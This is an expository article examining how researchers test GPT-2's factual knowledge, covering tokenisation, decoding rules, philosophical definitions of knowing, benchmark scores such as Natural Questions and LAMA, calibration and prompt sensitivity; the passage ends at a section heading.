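# What GPT-2 knows about the world, and whether its behaviour can show it

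## What is GPT-2, and what could it mean for it to know a fact?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes text and computes which words are likely to follow. The AI company OpenAI released it in stages during 2019. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Internet text is full of facts, and a program that predicts well what comes after "The capital of France is" must have picked up something about France, even though nobody gave it a list of facts to learn or rewarded it for true answers.

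It is hard to tell from GPT-2's answers exactly what it learned. It may fail to name a city that another test could recover from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and it may name the right city for a poor reason. The same doubt applies to newer models, though they are far larger and answer far better. GPT-2 is convenient to study because its weights are public, so anyone can run it, retrain it and look at every number it computes.

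### From text to probabilities

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the model in the 2019 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They built its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by starting with the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that often occur together. A common word is usually one token, including the space before it, while a rare word breaks into several. In an example from *Next token prediction with GPT*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, "One, two," becomes the token numbers 3198, 11, 734 and 11, and GPT-2 assigns a probability of 39.71% to the next token being 1115, which is " three".

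The probability of a whole text *x*, made up of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, is the product of such predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

For "The capital of France is Paris", the last factor is the probability of " Paris" given the five tokens before it, and it is the only factor that bears on the fact itself. During training, the penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and one of 0.01 gives 4.6. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. A page that named Lyon as the French capital would push the weights towards " Lyon" just as a correct page pushes them towards " Paris", but there are more correct pages. In its description of GPT-2, Hugging Face quotes OpenAI's warning that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

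These probabilities are forecasts about text, though it is easy to mistake them for degrees of confidence in a fact. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) lists several. After "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 94%. After "My name is", the most likely next word is "David", at 1.1%, because many other names would fit equally well.

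A prompt is the text given to a model to continue. The smallest GPT-2 splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a stored list of 768 numbers and adds a second list that marks the token's position. Twelve layers then revise these lists one after another, and the list a layer computes for a token is called the token's hidden state. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* explains that each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which treats each token separately. Each step adds its result, *o*, to the hidden state it received, *x*, giving *x* + *o*.

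The language model head, the last layer of GPT-2, then turns the final hidden state at " is" into probabilities. It is a table *W* with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens and 768 columns. Multiplying *W* by the hidden state *h* gives every token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\exp\,(Wh)_i}{\sum_j \exp\,(Wh)_j}$$

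All the layers below the head make up the trunk.

Researchers can also apply the head early, to the hidden state of a middle layer, and see which token it favours. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, did this with the second-smallest GPT-2, which has 24 layers. Their prompt gave France and Paris as a worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland. At layer 18 the top token was "Poland". The feed-forward step of layer 19 added a list of numbers to the hidden state that changed the top token to "Warsaw", and it stayed "Warsaw" in the later layers. Warsaw did not appear in the prompt, so the fact must have come from the weights. Merullo and colleagues also found that switching off feed-forward steps in the middle and upper layers harmed this kind of recall much more than it harmed copying an answer from the prompt.

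The head, which is the last step, can add errors of its own whatever the trunk has computed. A hidden state of 768 numbers cannot express every possible set of probabilities over 50,257 tokens, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. After "Taylor", for example, GPT-2 ranks the fragment "Sw" above the surname "Miller". Finlayson and colleagues think this is probably because the head's row for "Sw" resembles its row for "Swift".

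### Four sizes and eight million web pages

Radford and colleagues trained the same design in four sizes. They kept the name GPT-2 for the largest, but it now covers all four.

| Size | Weights, as first published | Layers | Numbers per hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 12 | 768 |
| Medium | 345 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| Large | 762 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| XL | 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 |

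OpenAI later corrected the first three counts to 124, 355 and 774 million, so the same models appear in the literature with two sets of numbers. Each model accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

Their training text, WebText, was meant to contain pages that somebody had thought worth reading. To find such pages without paying people to read them, the team collected 45 million links that had been posted on Reddit, a discussion site, and had received at least three points from other users. After cleaning the text and removing duplicates, the team had slightly more than 8 million documents, none from a link created after December 2017.

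The team also removed every Wikipedia page, because many test datasets draw on Wikipedia and an overlap between training text and test questions would have complicated the results. This matters for tests of factual knowledge, whose questions often come from Wikipedia or its companion database, Wikidata. When GPT-2 gets one right, it is not reproducing an article it saw on Wikipedia, though it could still be reproducing a copy or quotation from another site.

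A wrong answer becomes harder to interpret, because the fact may never have been in GPT-2's training text. Many news and travel pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, but the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century chemist may appear on Wikipedia and hardly anywhere else. If GPT-2 gets the birthplace wrong because it never saw it, the error is not evidence of how well the model stores or retrieves what it has read. Outsiders can rarely check whether a fact was included, since OpenAI published only a subset of WebText. Even if the fact was there, GPT-2 may not have learned it, since all four models still underfit WebText, meaning that they had not yet learned all they could from it.

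### One set of weights, several answers

The head produces 50,257 probabilities, and a separate rule uses them to pick one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 8% comes up about eight times in a hundred.

Under greedy decoding, the smallest GPT-2 continues "The capital of France is" with "the capital of the French Republic", then keeps repeating itself about the French Republic and its capital. One run of the same model with random sampling produced "that of the great French historian and poet Maurice de Loewie", who appears to be invented. Neither continuation mentions Paris, though another random sample might have.

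Both rules have well-known problems. Greedy decoding tends to get stuck or drift; *10 Prediction to Generation*, a set of lecture notes, shows it taking GPT-2 from "See you soon" to a string of *Lord of the Rings* titles. Sampling sometimes picks a very improbable token, so practitioners usually adjust the probabilities first. They may divide the scores by a temperature before the softmax, where a value below one favours the top tokens, or they may discard all but the *k* most probable tokens. OpenAI used the second method for the samples in its announcement, picked the samples by hand, and reported that getting a good one took a few tries. The text a reader sees from GPT-2 therefore depends on the weights, the decoding rule and some luck.

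The greedy continuation is also true, though uninformative, so it would be unfair to call it a wrong answer. " the" is an ordinary word to find after "The capital of France is". *Generating text*, a chapter of an online guide to language models, gives the same prompt to a 20-layer model that its author trained, and there " Paris" has a 98% chance of coming next. This difference may not mean that GPT-2 doesn't know the fact. When Finlayson and colleagues gave GPT-2 three sentences naming the capitals of the USA, India and the UK, followed by "The capital of Ghana is", it assigned 99% probability to "Acc", the first token of Accra, even though web pages surely mention Accra far less often than Paris. The comparison is loose, since the country differs and the model was probably the largest GPT-2 rather than the smallest. But unlike the bare prompt about France, the three examples made it clear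 that the name of a city should follow.

### Five things that "knows" could mean

Whether GPT-2 knows that Paris is the capital of France depends, then, on what one would accept as knowing it.

The least demanding standard is that the model produces the fact once, under some wording. Much of the research uses this standard, although a model can meet it by chance. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace the practice to a 2019 test by Petroni and colleagues, in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills a gap such as "The capital of Germany is __".

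We could instead require the model to produce the fact under every wording. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may put Berlin in that gap but put Hamburg after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Requiring Berlin both times rules out a model that has only learned one stock phrase, but it also rules out a model that has the fact and gets it wrong only because a sentence is clumsy.

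A ranking test compares the probability of " Paris" with those of " Lyon", " London" and other candidates. Because it ignores " the", it avoids the problem with the French prompt. But the experimenter has to choose the candidates, and Paris might rank first only because web pages mention it alongside France more often than any other city.

Recognition differs from recall in that the model is given a complete statement and has to classify it as true or false. People often recognise a name they could not have recalled. GPT-2 only continues text, so the experimenter has to use the prompt or an extra layer to get a true-or-false answer from it.

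The most demanding criterion is that the model can use the fact in further inference. Anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France and that the Seine flows through Paris can work out which river flows through the French capital. If a model completes those two statements correctly but fails to name the river that flows through the French capital, one might conclude that it has stored the two sentences without knowing either fact.

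These standards have counterparts in philosophy, where philosophers have long argued over what must be added to a true opinion to make it knowledge. Fierro and colleagues translate five accounts into conditions on a language model. Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. As a first approximation, they count a model as believing a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives, which is the ranking test. But Sartwell also holds that no belief stands alone, so they add that the model must believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. This amounts to the standard of use in inference, applied without limit. J. L. Austin's account, as they render it, is less strict, requiring the model to believe only the relevant consequences, and only most of the time.

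The traditional account of knowledge requires a justification as well as a true belief. For a model, the justification might be a sound chain of reasoning or a training document that states the fact. Linda Zagzebski requires that the belief arise from intellectual virtue, that is, from aiming at the truth. The nearest available test would distinguish recall from guessing inside the model. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic, not as something built out of belief. The crudest way to apply this view to a model is to say that the model knows whatever it outputs, and Fierro and colleagues advise against doing so.

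They tried some of these conditions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later model from Meta, with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. It therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals on the strict version of true belief, because its answers about eggs together imply that they are not. It does know this on Austin's account, because the rule about eggs holds for nearly all mammals. It also knows it on the traditional account, because it could give a correct step-by-step explanation. The first verdict looks too strict, since plenty of people who know what a platypus is would also agree, if asked quickly, that mammals do not lay eggs.

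Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The two groups also disagreed about how to define knowledge. About half of the computer scientists accepted true belief as knowledge, while about half of the philosophers rejected it. The groups had only roughly 50 and 40 people, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the disagreement over whether models know things is evidently partly about what "know" means.

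Some writers set aside what happens inside the model. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats an output such as "Paris" as a mere string until somebody interprets it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) says the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" functions as a knowledge claim whatever goes on in the model, and judges it as one. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, not just a single verbal report, before they speak of belief. Without choosing between these positions, we can still ask whether GPT-2's weights pick out Paris rather than Lyon as the capital of France, and which tests show the difference.

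### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying knowledge a system has, from performance, the behaviour that expresses it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that we need the same distinction to interpret the failures of machines. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has not forgotten the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, so clumsiness explains the dropped toys better than ignorance does.

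Sometimes a failure to show knowledge reflects real ignorance. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak. The shape of their vocal tract could have been the only reason, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

The distinction fits GPT-2 well, though Firestone's main subject is image recognition. GPT-2's performance depends on the wording of the prompt, the decoding rule, the model's tendency to favour ordinary continuations such as " the", and the limits of the head. Its competence is what its weights store. Similarly, an encoded fact is one that some test shows the model stores, and a recalled fact is an encoded fact that the model also produces when asked.

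"Performance" could become an excuse for every failure. The studies of infants and of Nim avoid this because the researchers identified a particular obstacle, removed it and looked again. This is harder to do with a language model. A puppet show does not teach a baby about gravity, but a common way to remove obstacles from a language model is to train it further, and further training on capitals can teach the model capitals it didn't know before.

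Researchers have four ways of looking for what GPT-2 has stored. They can give it a prompt and read the continuation. They can train a task head, a small new output layer that learns from labelled examples, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a task, often with all its weights free to change. Or they can bypass its output and train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a property in the lists of numbers that make up its hidden states.

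## How many factual questions did GPT-2 answer correctly?

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's recall of facts with Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people had typed into Google. The largest version of GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly.

The questions were closed-book, meaning that GPT-2 was given no document containing the answers. The prompt listed several example questions with their answers before the new question, which made a short answer the most likely continuation. Radford and colleagues scored by exact match, so an answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer word for word.

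GPT-2's score of 4.1% is hard to interpret without comparisons. A baseline that gave one stock answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where", got 1.0%. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than that, and the largest answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest. Systems that searched a collection of documents and copied an answer out of one got between 30% and 50%. Alec Radford also tried 100 of the questions from memory. A footnote gives his score as 17, then corrects it to 14 and adds that he should have got the other three. One person's score on 100 questions is a rough measure, but it suggests that these questions are hard for anyone who can't look things up. These figures are from 2019, and newer models have far surpassed GPT-2's score.

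The percentage also depends on the marking and on the choice of questions. In *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining*, Rosset, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained their own 1.5-billion-weight model with GPT-2's design on similar web text. It scored 6.1% on Natural Questions when its output had to match the reference answer exactly, and 8.0% when the output only had to contain that answer. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, it scored 17.8% by exact match. The examples in their prompt probably served mainly to show what an answer looks like, since one of them wrongly gives the length of the Nile as 6,250 miles, which is about 2,000 too many.

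### Calibration

GPT-2 assigns each answer it produces a probability of being the next piece of text. After a page of questions with correct answers, the most likely next piece of text may well be another correct answer, so the probability could serve as a measure of confidence. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. For example, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% should be right.

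Radford and colleagues describe GPT-2 as well calibrated on Natural Questions. They report that it was 63.1% accurate on the 1% of questions where its answer had the highest probability. That is about fifteen times its overall accuracy, so the probabilities clearly help to separate good answers from bad ones. But this doesn't show that the probabilities match how often the answers are right, which is what calibration means. If GPT-2 had given all those answers a probability of 99%, its accuracy on them would have been the same and it would have been badly overconfident.

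Their list of the 30 answers with the highest probabilities allows a rough check. The probabilities run from 83.4% down to 45.2% and average 59%, and 22 of the 30 answers, or 73%, are marked right. These are some of them:

| Question, in brief | GPT-2's answer | Probability | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of *On the Origin of Species* | Charles Darwin | 83.4% | Charles Darwin |
| Founder of the Ubuntu project | Mark Shuttleworth | 82.0% | Mark Shuttleworth |
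| Largest US state by land area | California | 59.2% | Alaska |
| State on Montana's western border | Montana | 52.3% | Idaho |
| Actor who plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones* | Peter Dinklage | 52.1% | Liam Cunningham |
| Who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve | Janet Yellen | 51.5% | The US president |
| River associated with Rome | the Tiber | 48.6% | the Tiber |

The wrong answers are mostly of the right kind and close to the topic. Asked which state borders Montana, GPT-2 answered Montana. It named Dinklage for a *Game of Thrones* role that another actor plays, and it answered Yellen when asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, a post she had held. Some of the marking is also questionable. Chernobyl was marked correct as the nuclear plant that blew up in Russia, although it is in Ukraine. "A" is the most common blood type in Sweden but was marked wrong, perhaps because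 the reference answer was more specific.

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bands according to their probability and comparing each band's accuracy with its average probability. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

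Here *B*ₘ is the set of answers in band *m*, and *n* is the total number of answers. In the list of 30, ten answers have probabilities between 50% and 60%, averaging 54%. Four of them (40%) are right, 14 percentage points below that average. Of the nine answers between 45% and 50%, eight (89%) are right, about 42 points above their average probability. These gaps mean little with so few answers in each band, so the list is too short to show whether GPT-2 was well calibrated.

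GPT-2 was not well calibrated on a larger set of tests. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) gave the second-largest GPT-2 multiple-choice questions and took each option's share of the total probability as the model's confidence in it. The model chose the right option 27% of the time, and its expected calibration error was 0.244, so its confidence was off by about 24 percentage points on average. The earlier finding of good calibration came from a different size of GPT-2 and a different kind of question, so both findings could be right. If they are, good calibration on one question format doesn't carry over to another.

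The same seems to be true of later models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model with 52 billion weights was well calibrated when labelling proposed answers as true or false. Models trained further on human feedback looked poorly calibrated, but dividing their scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this.

### Had GPT-2 already read the questions?

GPT-2 could have answered the Darwin question correctly because a web page in its training text contained the question and its answer. To test for this, Radford and colleagues looked for 8-grams, or runs of eight words, that occurred in both WebText and a test set, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They stored the 8-grams from WebText in Bloom filters, which are compact indexes that occasionally give false matches, and kept the rate of these below one in 100 million.

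None of the 30 questions listed in "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" appeared in WebText, GPT-2's training data. The paper also reports that, on average, 3.2% of the 8-grams in six language modelling test sets appeared in WebText, while 5.9% appeared in the test sets' own official training sets. Overlap with WebText improved GPT-2's results slightly. For example, about 15% of the news articles in CoQA, a reading comprehension test, were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those.

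An 8-gram check detects only shared wording, so it can miss text that contains the same fact. A page with the sentence "Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859" would supply the answer without sharing eight consecutive words with the question. This is appropriate for a test of recall, since GPT-2 has to have read a fact to recall it. But the check would also miss a quiz page that asked the same question in different words, so the result rules out only memorisation of questions with closely matching wording.

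### LAMA, a test made of gaps

To answer a question from Natural Questions correctly, a model must do several things at once, including giving an answer of the right length and form. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simpler test called LAMA ("language model analysis"). Most of it is built from facts written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Petroni and colleagues wrote a template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for born-in. Filling in the subject and leaving out the object gives "Dante was born in ___". The model then ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The score, called precision at 1, is the share of facts for which the model ranks the correct word first.

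Every answer has to be a single token. Longer answers would require the experimenter to choose how to search for them and how to compare answers of different lengths, and those choices would affect the score. The restriction excludes many facts, including any whose answer is Accra, because GPT-2's vocabulary splits that name into more than one token.

Petroni and colleagues left GPT-2 out of their own experiments because OpenAI had not yet released the largest version, and the small one had done so badly on Natural Questions. Others ran the test later. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, used the original hand-written prompts on about 29,000 facts from Wikidata. GPT-2 medium got 20.3% and GPT-2 XL got 22.8%, and both did much better after training on similar facts. Rosset and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on all four of LAMA's sources:

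| Source | Content | Facts in the original test | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 4.3% |
| T-REx | 41 relations from Wikidata | 34,039 | 22.8% |
| ConceptNet | Common sense, such as "Birds have feathers" | 11,458 | 12.3% |
| SQuAD | Quiz-like questions rewritten as statements | 305 | 11.5% |

GPT-2's score of 22.8% on T-REx is much higher than its 4.1% on Natural Questions, but stock answers also score much higher on T-REx. Petroni and colleagues calculated that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%. GPT-2 XL beats this baseline by only 0.8 percentage points, though the baseline has an unfair advantage because it takes the most common answers from the test itself.

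The average combines very different results for different relations. Two of the 41 relations are one-to-one, like the relation between a country and its capital, so repeating the same answer would rarely be right. The baseline gets under 2% on these, while GPT-2 XL, the largest version, gets 62%. On relations where many subjects share an object, GPT-2 XL gets 21.5% and the baseline 23.9%. The one-to-one result is much stronger evidence of stored facts, and GPT-2 XL had probably learned many capitals.

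Petroni and colleagues regard LAMA scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might have worked better. They compare this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for". Liu and colleagues give an example with BERT, a Google model that fills gaps using the words on both sides. For the relation between a place and its country, the original template "[X] is located in [Y]" scored 31%. Rewording it as "[X] is located in which country? In [Y]" raised the score to 51%, while the template that asked "which country or state?" scored only 20%, although the facts stored in BERT were the same each time. The lower-bound argument assumes that correct answers come from knowledge rather than lucky guesses, and the stock-answer baseline gives some reason to doubt this.

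### Knowing the answer and grasping the task

BERT's three scores differ because a model has to infer from the prompt what kind of answer is wanted. After "Dante was born in", 1265 is as true and as natural as Florence, but it counts as wrong in LAMA. A score therefore depends on both the model's factual knowledge and its ability to infer the expected kind of answer.

LAMBADA, another test in the GPT-2 paper, shows how much a score can depend on whether the model can tell what the task requires. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, and the test's makers chose passages in which people need at least 50 tokens of context to work the word out. The answer usually depends on the story and not on stored facts, so the test helps isolate problems with the task. GPT-2 got 52.66% right. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers could have continued the sentence but not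 ended it. The passage gave no sign that the sentence had to stop after one more word.

They then removed stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", from the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 63.24%. The filter eliminated more than a fifth of the errors without changing the model's weights, so those errors came from misreading the task, not from misunderstanding the story. An earlier system had considered only words that already appeared in the passage. That stricter filter would have lowered GPT-2's accuracy, because 19% of the correct words did not appear there.

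A hint in the prompt can have a similar effect. To get summaries of news articles, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short version of a long text. Without it, GPT-2's average score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. The example questions in the Natural Questions prompt are also a hint. GPT-2 failed 96% of the questions in that test, and it is hard to say how many it would have answered correctly with a better prompt.

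### Counting errors in free text

In a question-answering test, the experimenter chooses which facts to ask about. When GPT-2 writes a paragraph, the facts depend on what it happens to write, and someone has to pick out the claims before checking them. In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) checked text written by models of the GPT-2 design that they had trained themselves. They gave each model the title and opening sentence of a popular Wikipedia article, then checked the first five sentences of the continuation against Wikipedia and classified each as supported, refuted or impossible to verify.

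The score depends on whether one divides the supported sentences by all sentences or only by those that could be verified. When the paper's largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, sampled each token from the most probable ones, human checkers found 27% of all sentences supported and 41% of the verifiable ones. With beam search, which tracks several continuations and picks the one with the highest overall probability, the same model reached 45% and 65%.

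Much of that gain came from repetition. In one sample, the model repeated its prompt, a sentence about Princess Margaret, three times, and each copy counted as a true statement. When the checkers counted each supported statement only once, such statements made up 20.1% of all sentences under both methods. Beam search still produced fewer false statements, but it did not produce more distinct true ones.

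A sentence can also be partly true. *FActScore* (2023) therefore breaks a text *y* into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share of them that a chosen source *C* supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

*A*ᵧ is the list of atomic facts, and the bracket counts as 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if not. An example in *FactReasoner* (2025) has 14 atomic facts, of which the source supports six, so the score is 0.43. This score measures precision, and a model can raise it by writing less, since a single sentence that the source supports would score 1. *FactReasoner* therefore adds a measure of recall, the number of supported facts divided by a target number *K*, up to a maximum of 1. With a target of seven, the example's recall is 0.86, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall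 is 0.57.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that adding up statements also assumes that they all matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Adding them up doesn't test whether they belong together, either. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley that scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every statement in it, although the paragraph misleads the reader by treating different people with the same name as one person.

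Asking readers to mark mistakes is less reliable still. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, had ten people read each of 81 paragraphs by the smallest GPT-2 and 81 by the largest. The readers marked facts they knew to be wrong, such as a reference to "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau". They marked claims they would have had to look up as "Needs Google" and did not check them, so a plausible invention did not count as an error. The smallest GPT-2 also contradicted itself less often than most of the larger models in the study. Dou and colleagues suspect that its text was too incoherent to contain many claims clear enough to contradict.

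Even a perfect fact-checker would get a biased sample from a model's writing, because a model tends to write about common facts and leave out rare ones. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) avoided this by choosing the facts themselves. They took a passage from Wikipedia and compared its true next sentence with three false variants. In one example, the false variant says a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1987 instead of 1985. A model passes if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They tested all four sizes of GPT-2 along with newer models. Larger models generally did better within each family, but the best model overall reached only 58%.

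They then gave OPT-66B, a model from Meta with 66 billion weights, the passage and the opening words shared by the true and false sentences, and had it continue from there. More than half of its continuations didn't address the fact at all. Among those that did, 47% were true when the model had ranked the true sentence above the false one, and 5% were true when it had ranked the false one higher. The ranking was therefore a good guide to which facts the model would get right, but even when the true sentence ranked higher, about half of the continuations that addressed the fact were false.

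## Does a wrong answer show that the fact is missing?

When GPT-2 got a Natural Questions item wrong, the fact may have been missing from its weights, or the model may have stored the fact but failed to produce it. Some writers go further and argue that a wrong answer is hardly any evidence about what a language model has stored.

### Imitating writers who are wrong

People who take a quiz usually try to give the right answers, but GPT-2 was trained to predict what a writer would put next, and writers are often wrong. The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argues that because the training text came from thousands of people with gaps in what they knew, a model that predicts their text well must reproduce their ignorance and mistakes along with their knowledge. If so, prompting greatly underestimates what models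 can do.

Suppose that half of the people who write "The biggest US state is" on a web forum continue with "Texas", and 40% continue with "Alaska". A perfect predictor of forum posts would give Texas a probability of 50%, and greedy decoding would pick it. The same weights might still put Alaska first if the sentence seemed to come from a geography textbook. If *w* stands for the kind of writer, the probability of an answer is a mixture:

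$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{answer} \mid w, \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is in effect a guess about who is writing. A model that would give the right answer when continuing a well-informed writer's text can still give a wrong one if the prompt makes such a writer seem unlikely.

When a student gets half of a maths test wrong, we assume that the student hadn't learned half the material or got tired. But nost lists other ways to lose the same marks. A student might fail at random, fail on "solve for X" but not on "find X", or play the part of a weak student, who must keep making mistakes after the first one to stay in character. On this account, language models are always playing a part.

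The argument is strongest when a prompt gives little sign of what its writer knows. It explains less of GPT-2's result on Natural Questions, because the prompt there listed questions with their answers, which suggests a writer who knows the answers or has looked them up. The argument also shows only that a model could have facts it doesn't express, not that any particular model does. After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost had seen models get the same fact right, then wrong, then right again, and had stopped thinking of them as "knowing a fact" at all. The essay was published unfinished, with a note that its author no longer endorsed every claim in it.

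The essayist Gwern, who spent the summer of 2020 experimenting with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, made a similar point: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In most cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and sampling settings that worked. Another prompt might work no matter how many have failed. However, a correct answer doesn't always prove that the model knows the fact, since it can also guess correctly.

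Translation is a clearer case than most. In experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, which nost summarises, GPT-3 often failed to translate from French when its prompt contained no examples. In many of these failures, it didn't attempt a translation and instead produced an empty line or another French phrase. Adding examples helped, but nobody can learn French from a few pairs of sentences, so GPT-3 must already have been able to translate.

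### What small models know about presidents

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues used question-and-answer prompts to ask models of the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave the right names no significant probability. Somewhat larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington both times, and only models larger than these answered both questions correctly. According to a label on the chart, models with 100 million weights think every president is George Washington, and models with 3 billion understand the order.

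This seemed unfair to nost, who had seen models with under a billion weights write about much more obscure subjects with accuracy far above chance. The blogger therefore gave the GPT-2 models a list of all the presidents, with lines such as "John Adams, March 4, 1797 – March 4, 1801". Each model processed the list once, and its predictions at the start of each line were its probabilities for the first token of the next name. By the time it reached Thomas Jefferson, it had two complete lines as examples of what the list contained.

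The smaller models still gave the right name a low probability, but nost found that it often ranked in the top ten of all 50,257 possible tokens. A test that counted only the top guess would have missed this.

The top ten is a generous standard, however, because presidents share first names. Of the 45 presidencies from Washington's to Trump's first, 15 belong to a John, James, William or George. A model that kept those four names in its top ten on every line would pass a third of the time, even if it had stored nothing about the order. One could test for this by checking whether "Thomas" ranks higher on Jefferson's line than on the others, or by repeating the test with the list shuffled. The essay reports no such control, and its author expected other prompts to give different results. The results from the list make it doubtful that small models connect every presidency with Washington, but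 they don't show how much of the order the models had stored.

The two accounts are also closer than the chart's label suggests. Henighan and colleagues wrote that tiny models "appear to have trouble understanding the question", which is a claim about the task, not about missing facts. They found a similar intermediate stage when they asked for 6 times 4. The smallest models favoured small numbers near those in the question, somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest chose 24 with confidence. Marking only the top answer would have grouped the middle-sized models with the smallest, although the middle-sized ones had evidently learned something about multiplication.

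### How much the prompt matters

Liu and colleagues raised BERT's score on matching places to their countries from 19.78% to 51.08% by rewording the template. Most of the rise came from adding one word. A template ending with "which country?" and a gap scored 31.40%, and putting "In" before the gap raised the score to 51.08%. BERT could therefore produce at least some of the facts it got wrong under the worse templates.

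Adding examples to a prompt, like rewording it, can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann point out that a person asked who the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer plays for could correctly say Bayern Munich or Germany. The example "Ronaldo plays for Portugal" makes it clear that the answer should be a country. When they put ten such examples, about similar subjects, before each fill-in-the-blank question from LAMA's Wikidata facts, the accuracy of the larger BERT rose from 32.5% to 44.8%. Accuracy rose most for ambiguous relations such as "is a" and "located in", and least for unambiguous ones such as "capital of". One large gain came from grammar, because the template "is affiliated with the ___ religion" invites "Islamic" but the accepted answer was "Islam".

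Gains like these can come from clues in the example rather than from what the model already knew. BERT completed "Rodmarton is a" with "farmer", at 3.9%, although Rodmarton is an English village. After an unrelated example about an airport, the top answers were "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%). The airport example also indicated that Rodmarton was probably a place, and "town" and "village" are sensible guesses for any place with an English-sounding name. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that BERT knew what Rodmarton was, although Adolphs and colleagues take it as proof. With the example "Nantmor is a village" instead, "village" rose to 75.5%, but that example contains the answer. Trying the same prompts with an invented name would show how much of the improvement depended on Rodmarton itself.

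### Harder tests hide more in smaller models

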